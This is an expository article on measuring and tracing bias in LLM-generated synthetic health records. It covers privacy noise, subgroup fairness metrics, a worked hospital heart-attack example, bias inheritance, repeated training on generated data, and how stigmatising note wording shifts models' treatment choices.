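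Newer models that train directly on patient timelines may also inherit bias from their records. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* describes Delphi-2M, which adapts the design of GPT to sequences of diagnoses. It learned from 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a British research database, and can generate a person's possible illnesses over the next 20 years. Its predictions were only slightly worse on Danish disease registries, so what it learned is not specific to one country's records. But UK Biobank participants are volunteers, who tend to be healthier and better off than the general population. A good average result in Denmark can't show whether the generated futures are right for poorer patients or ethnic minorities in Britain.

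### Why privacy noise can cost small groups more

Hospitals that fine-tune a generator may add random noise during training so that it can't reveal too much about any one patient. The usual standard is differential privacy. Let *D* and *D*′ be two datasets that differ by one record, and let *F* be the training process. For any set of possible results *Y*, the process must satisfy

P(*F*(*D*) ∈ *Y*) ≤ e^ε × P(*F*(*D*′) ∈ *Y*) + δ

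No single patient's record may change the result by much. A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a small allowance for failure.

Susser and colleagues warn that this noise affects subgroups unevenly, and the usual training method may explain why. At each step, the program calculates how each record would change the model, caps the size of each change, adds the changes together and then adds noise. The amount of noise doesn't depend on which patients the records describe, so a group with 200 records in a step can have up to 20 times as much effect relative to the noise as a group with 10. The cap also tends to cut most from unusual records, because the model predicts them badly and would otherwise learn most from them.

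In *Evaluating Differentially Private Synthetic Data Generation in High-Stakes Domains*, Ramesh, Bauer and colleagues (2024) tested the effect on clinical notes from a Boston hospital. They fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model, once without noise and once with noise at ε = 8. Each note began with labels for diagnoses, ethnicity and sex, which kept the mix of these in the generated notes close to that in the real ones. The researchers then trained classifiers to assign the ten most common diagnoses and tested them on real notes. They also had a larger model, BioMistral-7B, write notes from examples in its prompt. The gaps in the table measure how much the classifiers' error rates differ between groups, with 0 meaning no difference.

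| Notes used for training | Accuracy score (F1) | Gap by race | Gap by sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Fine-tuned model, no noise | 0.61 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| Fine-tuned model, with noise | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| In-context examples, no noise | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.04 |

Noise widened the gap by race but hardly changed the gap by sex, which fits the explanation based on group size, since both sexes are large groups. But notes written from in-context examples produced almost as wide a racial gap without any noise, so part of the damage may come from poor notes in general. The comparison also leaves out groups with 100 or fewer notes in the test set, where the harm should be greatest if the group-size explanation is right.

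Noise added to protect privacy can also make the data less useful for common diagnoses. In *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models* (2025), a classifier trained on noise-protected discharge summaries scored only about 0.22. The summaries lost rare diagnostic patterns, but performance fell for nearly every diagnosis, including the most common.

Better methods may avoid much of this loss. *Privacy-Preserving Generation of Clinical Narratives from Medical Terminologies* (2025) describes Term2Note, which protects the medical terms and the text of the notes separately, then writes each section of a note from the terms. Classifiers trained on its notes performed about as well as those trained on real ones. But an overall score can hide a serious loss for a small group. If accuracy fell from 80% to 60% for a group that makes up 5% of patients, overall accuracy would drop by one percentage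 point.

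## How to measure whether generated records are fair

Because an overall score can hide a failure in one group, a fairness evaluation has to examine the groups separately, and it has to check more than their size. A workable order is:

1. Fix the intended use and the reference table.
2. Extract each patient's attributes and count the missing ones separately.
3. Compute representation gaps with margins of error.
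4. Compare features, and the links between them, within each subgroup.
5. Do the same for combinations of attributes.
6. Generate the data again and see whether the results hold.
7. Change the patient's demographic details and compare the output.
8. Train a model on the generated records and count its errors on real patients, by subgroup.

An invented example can illustrate all eight. A hospital wants a model that flags heart attacks among emergency patients with chest pain or breathlessness, and an LLM writes 1,000 records to train it. The table compares the hospital's real patients with the 980 generated records that state the patient's sex.

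| Group | Real share | Generated share | Real heart attack rate | Generated heart attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women 65 and over | 24% | 23.5% | 25% | 10% |
| Women under 65 | 26% | 26.5% | 10% | 10% |
| Men 65 and over | 16% | 16.5% | 30% | 40% |
| Men under 65 | 34% | 33.5% | 20% | 26% |
| Everyone | 100% | 100% | 20% | 20% |

### The use decides the test

Pilgram and El Emam (2025), in *Practical Applications of Synthetic Data Generation*, argue that people should evaluate synthetic data according to its purpose. If researchers will use the records to study inequality, an analysis of them should reach the same conclusions as an analysis of real patients. Researchers can check whether a difference between groups has the same direction and statistical significance in both datasets, and how far the confidence intervals overlap. For a prediction model like the hospital's, errors on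 real patients matter most.

The reference table should list each subgroup's share and the features that matter for the use, here the heart attack rate. The hospital's own patients are a natural reference because the model will serve that hospital. But *Rethinking Trust in Synthetic Health Data*, which draws on seven European projects, warns that evaluation tools often assume the real source data are complete and unbiased. If the hospital's doctors overlook heart attacks in women, the table will understate women's heart attack rate, and generated records that match it will still pass the check.

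### Shares and margins of error

Twenty of the 1,000 records don't state the patient's sex. Missing labels distorted several of the gaps that Huang and colleagues reported, so an evaluator should work out how much the missing labels could change the result. Of the other 980 patients, 490 (50%) are women, the same share as in the reference. The share would be 51% if all 20 unlabelled patients were women and 49% if all were men, so the missing labels make no important difference here.

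Chance also moves the shares. For a share *p* among *n* independent records, the usual 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With *p* = 0.5 and *n* = 1,000, this is about 3 percentage points, so a two-point gap in a dataset of this size is no evidence of bias.

The chi-square test checks all the groups together. If *O*ₖ is the number of generated records in group *k* and *E*ₖ is the number that the reference shares predict, the statistic is

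χ² = Σ (*O*ₖ − *E*ₖ)² / *E*ₖ

For the hospital's four groups, the chi-square statistic is 0.47. Chance alone would produce a value above 7.81 only 5% of the time, so the dataset passes this test easily.

The χ² statistic measures the strength of the evidence for bias, not the size of the bias. If women should be 50% of patients and are 51%, χ² is 0.4 with 1,000 records and 40 with 100,000. A large dataset can therefore fail the test because of a trivial gap, so the report should include the gap and its margin alongside the test result.

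Both calculations also assume that the records are independent. Records from the same prompt tend to resemble each other, so an audit that pools several prompts has less information than the same number of independent records would provide. Keough calculated that treating all 28,800 depression responses as independent would have made the standard errors four to seven times too small, and therefore analyzed the average for each combination of model and patient profile.

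*Zero-shot multimodal pain estimation via synthetic pain simulation and domain-invariant learning* uses the chi-square test to check whether 50,000 simulated patients are split evenly across age bands, ethnic groups and sexes. The printed statistics look too small for the printed percentages. For example, 50.3% women among 50,000 patients gives a statistic of about 1.8, but the paper reports 0.18. The data would pass either way. However, the paper's table checks age, ethnicity and sex separately, so a dataset could pass all three checks even if every elderly patient were a man.

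### When a group has five records

The three-point margin is useless for a very small group. If a group makes up 0.5% of patients, 1,000 records will include about five of its members, but the count could easily range from one to ten by chance. An evaluator could not tell a generator that halves the group's share from one that doubles it. Symptom rates within the group are even harder to judge. If two of the five patients have severe pain, the true rate in the generator's output could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 85%.

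Getting 100 such patients would take about 20,000 records. An option that needs fewer records is to name the group in the prompt and generate several hundred of its members, as Keough did with transgender patients. Researchers can then properly test how the model portrays the group, but not how often it would include them unprompted.

Percentage points also understate errors about small groups. Bhanot, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *The Problem of Fairness in Synthetic Healthcare Data*, avoid this by comparing odds, using a measure they call log disparity:

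log disparity = log [ odds of belonging to the group in the generated data / odds in the real data ]

The odds for a share *p* are *p* / (1 − *p*). A group that falls from 2% to 1% has a representation gap of one percentage point, but its odds ratio is 0.49. Bhanot and colleagues count a group as under-represented if the ratio is below 0.9 and as severely under-represented if it is below 0.8, with matching limits for over-representation. They adapted the 0.8 limit from the "80 percent rule" that American regulators use to check for discrimination in hiring.

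The measure can be too sensitive for large groups. If the share of women falls from 50% to 47%, the ratio is 0.89 and crosses the first limit, although chance could produce that difference in 1,000 records. Bhanot and colleagues therefore pair the ratio with a significance test.

### The right number of patients with the wrong illness

The hospital's dataset has the right shares, but its heart attack rates for each sex are wrong. Only 10% of the generated women have a heart attack, compared with 17% of real women, while the rate for men is 31% instead of 23%. These two errors cancel out, so the overall rate still matches the real one.

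This is a failure of subgroup fidelity, which is how closely the generated records of one subgroup match real records of that subgroup. For a yes-or-no feature such as a heart attack, comparing rates is enough. For a measurement such as blood pressure, an evaluator should compare the whole distribution, because two groups can share an average and have very different extremes. One common measure is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the two cumulative curves:

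KS = max over *x* of |*F*(generated, *x*) − *F*(real, *x*)|

Here *F* is the proportion of patients in the subgroup with a value of *x* or less.

Correlations between features also need to be compared within each subgroup. In the hospital's real records, the heart attack rate among women rises with age from 10% to 25%, a correlation of about 0.2. In the generated records, the rate among women doesn't change with age, so the correlation is zero. When there are many features, a generated subgroup can be compared with the real one by measuring the distance between their correlation tables, as Keough did for depression symptoms.

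Bhanot and colleagues demonstrated this kind of failure before researchers commonly used LLMs for health data. They examined three published datasets from HealthGAN, which trains one neural network to produce records and another to distinguish them from real ones. The synthetic version of MIMIC-III, a large American intensive care database, had too few Black patients, too many white and Asian ones, and too few patients who died.

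HealthGAN also generated a synthetic version of an American survey of how people spend their time, and the shares of each sex and age group were nearly right. Bhanot and colleagues then compared average sleep across the days of the week. The synthetic data followed the real pattern quite well for people aged 15 to 24. For people aged 75 and over, average sleep was about right overall but often rose and fell on the wrong days.

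Part of that result may come from the measure. Older people's sleep varied by only about an hour, compared with three hours for young people, and small errors can easily lower the correlation between two nearly flat lines. The oldest group also ranked poorly on a second measure, which counts how often the real and synthetic lines move in the same direction, but the two measures gave different results for people aged 25 to 34. In the third dataset, insurance claims for more than 280,000 children with autism, the synthetic records reproduced the timing of several diagnoses less accurately for Asian children than for others.

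### Combinations of attributes

The hospital would be wrong to address the gap between men and women by raising the heart attack rate for all generated women, because the rate for women under 65 is already correct. The error is entirely among women aged 65 and over, where 23 of 230 generated patients (10%) have a heart attack, compared with 25% of real patients. The margin of error for the 10% is about four percentage points, so chance can't explain the difference.

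Combining attributes quickly produces many small groups. Keough's design had 120 profiles, so a test with a 5% false alarm rate would flag about six of them even if nothing were wrong. Bhanot and colleagues tested every combination and used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected proportion of false alarms among the groups it flags. In the sleep data, they found slightly too few women aged 75 and over and too many men aged 25 to 34, although neither sex nor age had looked wrong on its own.

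An evaluator can also pick out a favourable result more easily from a long list of combinations, so it is safer to name the important combinations in advance. For a heart attack model, older women are an obvious choice.

### Generate it again

A single dataset might be unusually good or bad. Pilgram and El Emam report that estimates from synthetic data stop becoming more reliable after about ten datasets. The hospital would generate ten sets of 1,000 records and check the heart attack rate for older women in each. If the rate stays between 7% and 13%, the generator is at fault, but if it swings between 5% and 30%, no single dataset is safe to use.

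*High‐Fidelity Synthetic Data Replicates Clinical Prediction Performance in a Million‐Patient Diabetes Cohort* recommends generating several synthetic copies of the data and discarding those with medically implausible patterns. This is a reasonable way to choose a dataset, but it can make an unreliable generator look dependable. A developer who keeps one copy in ten should report the nine discarded and run the final test on patients whose data were not used to make the choice.

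### Swapping the patient's sex or race

Comparing groups can't show whether the model responds to the patient's sex or to something correlated with it. To test this, the hospital writes 100 outlines of older patients, each with fixed symptoms and history, and has the LLM complete every outline twice, once for a woman and once for a man. Suppose the model includes a heart attack in the records of 12 women and 38 men. In 28 pairs only the man has one, and in two pairs only the woman does.

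Some pairs would differ by chance. About a third of Keough's repeated depression responses changed severity band although the prompt was the same. The hospital should also run each unchanged outline twice to measure this variation. Chance differences would go in both directions about equally, so the imbalance of 28 to 2 is the evidence that sex affects the records.

The swap resembles a formal idea called counterfactual fairness, which *FairTabGen* (2025) applies to synthetic health tables. Let *G* be the patient's group, *X* the other recorded features and *Ŷ* the model's prediction. The prediction is counterfactually fair if, for every outcome *y* and every other group *g*′,

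P(*Ŷ* with *G* set to *g* = *y* | *X* = *x*, *G* = *g*) = P(*Ŷ* with *G* set to *g*′ = *y* | *X* = *x*, *G* = *g*)

Under this definition, a patient would have received the same prediction had they belonged to another group. This is a stricter test than changing the group label in a note. If a patient had been born a man, his hormones, job and medical history might also have differed, and the definition allows for those changes. Changing only the label holds these features fixed, so it measures only the label's effect.

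Causal fairness asks which routes from group to prediction are acceptable. Writing do(*G* = *g*) for setting a patient's group, as opposed to merely observing it, the total effect is

P(*Ŷ* = 1 | do(*G* = *g*)) − P(*Ŷ* = 1 | do(*G* = *g*′))

Some of this effect may run through another feature *M*, such as smoking. Holding *M* at a fixed value *m* leaves the direct effect:

P(*Ŷ* = 1 | do(*G* = *g*, *M* = *m*)) − P(*Ŷ* = 1 | do(*G* = *g*′, *M* = *m*))

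A prediction is fair in this sense if the routes that people judge unacceptable have no effect on it. That judgement is difficult in medicine. In *Probabilistic Versus Deep Generative Models*, Alattal, Draghi and colleagues (2026) tested a generator that can cut the causal link between ethnicity and disease, but they left the link in place because ethnicity can matter for diagnosis. The calculation also needs a diagram of what causes what, and the data alone are rarely enough to show which diagram is right.

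### Train on synthetic, test on real

The final step is to train a model on the generated records and measure its errors on real patients. The test patients must be real because generated ones could contain the same mistakes as the training data. Their records must also not have been used to train or prompt the generator.

Suppose the hospital tests its model on 2,000 real patients and compares it with a model trained on real records.

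| Group | Real heart attacks | Caught after training on generated records | Caught after training on real records | False alarms, generated | False alarms, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women 65 and over | 120 | 50% | 78% | 5% | 12% |
| Women under 65 | 52 | 75% | 77% | 7% | 7% |
| Men 65 and over | 96 | 85% | 80% | 20% | 14% |
| Men under 65 | 136 | 80% | 79% | 12% | 10% |

Training on generated records instead of real ones to protect privacy lowers overall accuracy only from 88% to 86%, but the resulting model misses half of the heart attacks in older women. The margin of error on that 50% is about nine percentage points, too small to explain the loss in detection.

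Pilgram and El Emam explain that the second model helps identify the cause of poor results. If a model trained on real records performs well and one trained on generated records doesn't, the generator has failed. If both perform badly, the real records were probably unsuited to the task.

Several measures turn such a table into a single number. The demographic parity difference compares how often the model flags each group:

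P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *G* = *a*) − P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *G* = *b*)

Equalised odds compares errors instead. It requires the model to catch the same proportion of sick patients in each group, and to raise false alarms for the same proportion of healthy ones:

P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = *i*, *G* = *a*) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = *i*, *G* = *b*), for *i* = 0 and 1

*Y* is the patient's true condition. A common summary is the larger of the two differences between groups. Across the hospital's four groups, it is 0.35 for the model trained on generated records (the difference between catch rates of 85% and 50%) and 0.07 for the model trained on real records.

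Demographic parity is harder to interpret. The model trained on generated records flags 16% of older women and 40% of older men, a difference of −23 points (calculated before rounding). The model trained on real records has a difference of −5 points, the same as the real difference in heart attack rates, so a value of zero would be wrong. Pilgram and El Emam warn that this measure and the differences in error rates can mislead on their own because zero counts as the correct answer, while many diseases differ between groups. An evaluator needs to know the true difference, or at least the result from a model trained on real data.

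Alattal and colleagues ran this kind of test on five older types of generator, none of them a language model. They used each generator to produce 150 versions of a heart dataset and a diabetes dataset, trained classifiers on every version and compared the results for Asian patients with those for other ethnic groups. Besides equalised odds, they measured accuracy parity, which requires equal accuracy in each group, and predictive rate parity, which requires positive predictions to be right equally often across groups. Some generators produced equalised odds ratios that differed from the ideal value of 1 by more than 100%.

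One generator, a variational autoencoder, left at least one ethnic group out of each dataset. A classifier trained on its heart data was still 90.4% accurate, compared with 91.4% when trained on the original data. Accuracy was a poor guide even with the original data, because the classifier trained on it detected only 46% of heart attacks. The original heart data were also synthetic, so this half of the study didn't test performance on real patients.

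### Correct prevalence can produce unequal errors

Error rates often differ between groups even when the records have the right disease rate in every group and the symptoms are equally informative in each.

Suppose a disease affects 30% of group A and 10% of group B. In both groups, a symptom score averages 0 for healthy patients and 2 for sick ones, with a standard deviation of 1. A model that has learned the correct rates flags anyone whose probability of disease is above 20%. Because the disease is rarer in group B, its members reach that probability at a score of 1.41, compared with 0.73 in group A. The model flags 90% of sick patients in group A but only 72% in group B. It also wrongly flags 23% of healthy patients in group A and 8% in group B.

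The developer could equalise these errors by generating records in which the disease affects 20% of both groups. The model would then use a cut-off of 1 for everyone, catch 84% of people with the disease and raise false alarms for 16% of people without it. But its probabilities would be wrong for both groups, and an alarm would be correct 69% of the time in group A and 37% of the time in group B.

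The probability that an alarm is correct depends on the prevalence π as well as the catch rate (TPR) and the false alarm rate (FPR):

P(sick | alarm) = TPR × π / (TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π))

If a model has the same error rates for two groups but the condition is less common in one, its alarms will be less reliable for that group unless it never raises a false alarm. No dataset can remove this conflict, so the people who will use the model have to choose between equal error rates and equally reliable alarms. For heart attacks, where a missed case can be fatal, detecting the same share of cases in each group probably matters more than making alarms equally reliable.

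### Groups with no reference figures

Much of this procedure needs real figures, and for some groups they don't exist. Keough's audit had no usable depression benchmark for multiracial or transgender adults. Following an executive order, the agency that runs the National Health Interview Survey has since made its 2024 gender identity answers unavailable even to approved researchers, and it dropped the questions in 2025. The census does give a population share for Native Americans, but it is 0.7%, or about seven people in 1,000 records, and disease figures for this group often come from small samples.

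An evaluator can still check whether the group appears in the records at all, and whether the form or prompt allows for it. If the only options are "male" and "female", the evaluator can't identify transgender patients, however many the dataset includes.

Comparing models can also reveal errors. Keough's four models produced such different results for depression among transgender patients that some of them must be wrong. Similar results would be weaker evidence of accuracy, because models trained on similar text can share the same mistake.

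Evaluators can also use swapping when they have no reference figures. If changing only the patient's gender identity adds drug use or a suicide attempt to a case about a broken wrist, they can question the addition without knowing how common either is in that group.

Repeated runs can show whether a model is less consistent about one group. The comparison is more reliable among profiles with similar average severity scores, because scores near zero have little room to vary. In Keough's data, low-income profiles varied less from run to run than high-income ones with similar averages. Without this adjustment, they seemed to vary more, but they also had higher scores. Transgender profiles varied more than cisgender ones even after the adjustment, so that result is more trustworthy.

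Testing a model on real patients requires their diagnoses and group labels but not a national prevalence figure, so a clinic with enough transgender patients could measure the model's errors for them. Often, though, there are too few patients in a group to do this. *The world’s oldest living culture leads the way with interpretable generative AI* describes a mental health project for Aboriginal women during and after pregnancy. Its researchers tested their models on real data they had set aside, but had too few participants to compare results by age, region or language group. They propose that future checks follow protocols governed by the community. Community members may also recognise a false portrayal that no available statistic would reveal.

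None of these checks can show that the average severity or prevalence is right. For that, somebody has to collect the missing data.

### How often researchers check

Few studies of synthetic health data measure fairness. Kaabachi, Despraz and colleagues, in *A Scoping Review of Privacy and Utility Metrics in Medical Synthetic Data*, examined 73 studies of synthetic tables and patient timelines from 2018 to July 2024. These studies used measures of general similarity to real data 153 times, measures of performance on a particular task 63 times, and fairness measures three times. They tested privacy more often than fairness, but only 46% of the studies that offered synthetic data as a way to protect privacy tested whether it did.

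Later reviews show little sign of change. Miletic and Sariyar (2025), in *Synthetic data generation methods for longitudinal and time series health data*, found that all 115 studies they reviewed measured usefulness and 30% measured privacy, and they call fairness underexplored. Nafis, Esnaola and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Challenges and Guidelines in Evaluating Synthetic Tabular Data*, grouped the evaluation methods in 134 studies under usefulness, similarity and privacy, with no category for fairness. Only about 7% of those studies had experts in the field review the data.

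Most of this evidence concerns older generators. For language models, Rao and colleagues report that 20% of the 59 studies they reviewed assessed privacy and 27% examined the generated data directly instead of relying only on a later task. They have no category for fairness either, so their review doesn't show how many studies measured it, though one of the studies reports narrower performance gaps between demographic groups.

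Not all newer evaluation tools measure fairness. *Improving Clinical Validity in Synthetic Electronic Health Record Generation Using Best-of-N Sampling* (July 2026) scores data on medical validity, similarity, usefulness and privacy, but not fairness. *Memisis* (2026) describes a system that weighs fairness, usefulness and privacy while it generates a table, and calls for checks on combinations of attributes.

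Published subgroup results are often hard to use. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, a 2026 review of diagnostic AI in general, found 46 publications with figures on subgroups or fairness. Only 12 gave the size of each subgroup, the uncertainty of the results and, where one applied, the cut-off for a positive prediction. Without those details, a reader can't tell a real difference between groups from chance variation in a small subgroup.

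## What biased records do to the models and clinicians that learn from them

Skewed generated records can cause harm only when someone uses them. A hospital might train a prediction model on them, a language model might use them as context when suggesting a treatment, or a student might practise on them. Researchers have tested some of the steps between these uses and a patient's care fairly well, but have not tested others.

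### How a missing group raises a model's error rate

Suppose a blood marker averages 0 in healthy people, 4 in men with a certain disease and 2 in women with it, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. Half the patients of each sex have the disease. A model trained on the marker alone will learn the cut-off that gives the fewest errors on its training records, so the cut-off depends on who is in those records.

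| Women's share of training records | Cut-off | Sick women caught | Sick men caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.33 | 75% | 99.6% |
| 5% | 1.92 | 53% | 98% |
| 0% | 2.00 | 50% | 98% |

Women made up about 5% of the hypertension records Yi-34B generated. A model trained on records with so few women learns what the disease looks like in men and misses nearly half of the women who have it. Adding a column for sex would let the model learn a lower cut-off for women, but only if the records include enough of them.

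If the marker behaved the same way in both sexes, a cut-off learned from men would also work for women, and the absence of women from the data would do little harm. A representation gap is therefore most dangerous for diseases that differ between groups.

### How a false link becomes a shortcut

A prediction model uses any pattern that reduces its errors on the training data, whether or not the pattern holds for real patients. Llama's mental health notes, for instance, mentioned cocaine about 3.6 times as often for Afro-Caribbean patients as for White British ones. Suppose that 10% of patients in both groups use cocaine, but generated notes record it for 36% of Afro-Caribbean patients and 10% of White British patients. For a patient with a symptom that is twice as common in users as in non-users, a model trained on those notes would put the probability of cocaine use at 53% if the patient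 is Afro-Caribbean and 18% if the patient is White British, when the correct figure for both is 18%.

Hiding ethnicity from the model may not solve this, because other columns can contain some of the same information, as Recasens and colleagues found with criminal records. According to *Beyond Privacy* (2023), a model trained on synthetic data that seems fair can still make unfair predictions, although a carefully constrained generator can produce fair data from unfair records.

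### Bias inherited from generated training text

*Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model picks up bias from generated text. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on a mixture of real biographies and text the model had written, in which generated text made up 0, 5, 10, 20 or 50% of the total. They deliberately prompted for six kinds of bias and added a neutral version with no gender cues. They then tested the fine-tuned models on identifying people's professions, recommending candidates for jobs and suggesting salaries.

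The models became more accurate on men's biographies and less accurate on women's, regardless of the kind or amount of bias. Suggested salaries rose for both sexes, but generally more for men.

The neutral version is the closest to how most people generate data. In it, Llama wrote more women than men for five of the six professions, including professor and software engineer, yet accuracy on women's biographies still fell, so a shortage of women can't explain the loss. How the text described women, or linked them to professions, probably mattered more, and a developer who checked only the representation gap would have missed it.

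Training on biased text can also shift a model in the opposite direction from the bias. When Li and colleagues replaced half of 89,600 real biographies with biased generated ones and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the mix, its suggested salaries and hiring rates rose for women and fell for men. They suspect the model's earlier fairness training is responsible, but did not test this. In separate experiments on cultural bias, using generated text for 10 or 20% of the training data improved performance on tasks only loosely related to the bias, while performance on tasks such as detecting misogyny generally got worse.

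Even bland training text can change a model's biases. In *LLM See, LLM Do* (2024), researchers trained models on other models' answers to neutral prompts. In one pairing of Llama 2 models, a score for disability bias rose from 7.7% to 13.9%. But some trained models ended up less biased than the models that wrote their training text, so a model's bias doesn't reliably predict the bias of models trained on its answers.

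None of these experiments used health data. The closest medical evidence comes from Ramesh, Bauer and colleagues, who found a wider racial gap after training classifiers on generated clinical notes, though poorly written notes may explain part of it.

### Training on generated data again and again

Generated text can also enter the training data of later models. Nearly a third of American hospitals have deployed generative AI, according to figures cited in a 2026 medical study described below, and the notes it drafts stay in patients' files.

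In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) repeated this cycle five times with a small Qwen model and 27,752 biographies. In each round, the model wrote new biographies, either by continuing the opening words of real ones or by imitating three examples. The researchers then trained either the same model or a fresh copy on the new text. Their fairness score is the squared difference between how often the model correctly identifies men's and women's professions, averaged over 28 professions, so a score of zero means no difference.

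| How the model wrote biographies | Model trained in each round | Score after real data only | After round 1 | After round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing real openings | Same model | 13.2 | 15.8 | 19.4 |
| Continuing real openings | Fresh copy | 13.2 | 17.5 | 17.9 |
| Imitating examples | Same model | 13.2 | 16.4 | 13.5 |
| Imitating examples | Fresh copy | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.9 |

In all four set-ups, the gap widened after the first round of generated data. After that, the pattern is less clear, and scores often moved by two or three points between rounds. By the time of the apparent recovery in the third row, the model had become worse for everyone. Its accuracy had fallen from 80% to 72%, and its score on a general knowledge test had dropped to 25%, about what guessing would achieve.

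In the first set-up, the gap grew while perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, improved from 16.1 to 10.6. Proskurina and colleagues take this as a sign that bias can grow unnoticed. But they measured perplexity on each round's own training text, and generated text is often easier to predict, so the improvement is weak evidence of better quality.

### Repeated training on medical records

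In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026), He, Xiang and colleagues ran the same kind of loop on medical data. They trained a model on real records, had it write new ones, trained a fresh copy on those alone and repeated the process for four generations. When they did this with GPT-2, an old, small model, and 216,307 chest X-ray reports, the vocabulary shrank from 12,078 words to about 200. Masses, nodules and fractures disappeared from the sample they checked.

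Simple measures of variety, such as vocabulary size, can miss the damage. When He and colleagues repeated the test on 1,000 eye clinic notes with the larger Qwen3-8B, the vocabulary more than tripled, but the new words were mostly irrelevant, and terms for types of glaucoma became 78.5% less frequent.

In another test, a model wrote reports on real X-rays but was trained only on the previous generation's reports. The share of reports that gave false reassurance about a serious finding rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. An increase is plausible, but some of the paper's other figures conflict. In one passage, detection of collapsed lungs falls from 82% to 30%, but in another the model reports a collapsed lung in 95% of all images. A combined safety score falls by 55% in one place and 70% in another.

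Two doctors also edited 100 discharge summaries until they were fit to use. They rewrote 57% of the text from the model trained on real summaries and about 88% of the text from the third and fourth generations. The 57% figure shows that the starting model was weak, so a better one might decline more slowly.

The paper's evidence on patient groups comes from generated X-ray images, not text. Over four generations, the share of male patients rose from 53% to about 70%, and ages narrowed towards 60. Under the sharpening formula, a small imbalance like this can compound. If each generation raises the odds of a male patient to the power 1.6 (a value chosen here to fit the result), men's share goes from 53% to 55%, 58%, 62% and 69%. If half of each generation's training data is real, men's share levels off at about 61% in the same calculation.

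Mixing in real images worked better than that. When half the data was real, men's share was 52.6% after four generations. The theory in *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) gives two conditions that help keep bias stable. The model must closely reproduce the proportions in its training data, and each round must include enough fresh data labelled by people. Language models often fail the first condition, so the second matters more.

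Real data also helped with text, but not on every measure. After four generations, perplexity on real text was 212 with no real reports, about 39 times its starting value, and 8 with 25% real reports. But the reports generated with the 25% mixture still used just 43 different words. Generating five times as many reports instead of adding real ones made perplexity worse. In experiments by Li and colleagues, the gap between men's and women's suggested salaries kept growing over several rounds even though half the data in each round was real.

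These loops were deliberately closed. Real hospital records will contain a mix of human, edited and generated text, and He and colleagues accept that any decline in them may be slower. Nobody appears to have tested whether repeated training on generated clinical text shifts the mix of patients or widens the gap in errors between groups.

### How the wording of a note changes treatment

A biased record can also affect a decision without being used for training, if a model reads it and then recommends a treatment. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Artificial Intolerance* with pairs of notes that described the same patient, with identical vital signs and test results. One note was neutral, and the other contained up to 21 stigmatising phrases: seven expressing doubt about the patient, seven blaming the patient and seven insulting the patient's character. For example, a man who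 "still has 10/10 pain" in the neutral note is "insisting" that he does in the other.

The notes covered sickle cell disease, obesity with knee pain, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia. The researchers wrote 15 versions for each condition and varied the patient's name, age, sex and race in 128 ways, which made 1,920 notes per condition and 7,680 in all. In the sickle cell notes, every patient was Black, and sexual orientation varied instead of race. The researchers gave every note to nine models: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4, DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5, Qwen 3.5, MiniMax M2.5 and GLM-5.

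Each model had to choose one of four treatments. The least intensive scored 0, the two intermediate options each scored 50, and the most intensive scored 100. For knee pain, the model could continue the current plan (0), order a scan or refer the patient to a surgeon (50 each), or do both (100).

All nine models tended towards less intensive treatment when given the stigmatising notes. A single sentence produced a statistically significant shift, and more sentences produced a larger one. Phrases expressing doubt about the patient had the greatest effect on treatment. The shift was largest for fibromyalgia, which has no objective test to support the patient's account, and smallest for sickle cell disease. Decisions changed most in Qwen and DeepSeek and least in GLM.

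The models also answered a questionnaire that measures clinicians' attitudes, such as respect for the patient and belief that the patient is likely to exaggerate. Their answers became more negative for every condition, most sharply for sickle cell disease. Wording affected both treatment and attitudes far more than the patient's demographic details did. An audit that changes only a patient's race could therefore pass a model that treats patients worse when a doctor has written about them with suspicion.

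Huang, Zhou and colleagues tried two remedies on the most affected model for each condition. Letting the model reason longer reduced the shift but did not remove it. Asking it to first rewrite the note in neutral language worked less well.

The paired notes differ slightly in facts as well as tone. In the neutral sickle cell note, the patient "sometimes" needs more oxycodone than prescribed, while in the other he "frequently overuses" it and swears at a nurse. These factual differences may explain some of the shift. More treatment is also not always better care, so a lower score doesn't prove the patient would have been worse off.

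More importantly for generated data, experts wrote these notes, so the experiment shows what stigmatising wording does but not how often models produce it. *Study Finds Large Language Models (LLMs) Use Stigmatizing Language*, from the American hospital group Mass General Brigham, gives some evidence on how often they do. Researchers found such language in more than 35% of models' answers about alcohol and drug problems, and targeted prompts reduced it substantially. But these were answers to questions, not patient records, and researchers have yet to combine the two tests by generating notes for different groups and measuring how the wording changes treatment.

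Stigmatising wording also affects clinicians. Huang, Zhou and colleagues cite experiments by Goddu and colleagues (2018) and Sheth and colleagues (2025) in which it led doctors or trainees to choose less intensive treatment. A generated note with such wording could plausibly influence a human reader as well as a model.

### What students might learn from stereotyped cases

Doctors diagnose partly by judging how likely a disease is in a given kind of patient, and the cases they study help form that judgement. In the figures used for the open-model audit, about 33% of real American sarcoidosis patients are Black, compared with 12% of the population. By those figures, Black people are about 3.6 times as likely as others to have the disease. Someone who inferred the risk from GPT-4's cases, 96.6% of which were Black patients, would conclude that Black people are about 200 times as likely to have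 it.

No student would do that calculation, and lectures and real patients would correct much of the error. But a student who has seen only such cases might think of sarcoidosis too late in a white man, or settle on it too early in a Black woman who has tuberculosis. A student who practises on the simulated HIV-prevention interviews could learn to guess a patient's sexual behaviour from his orientation instead of asking.

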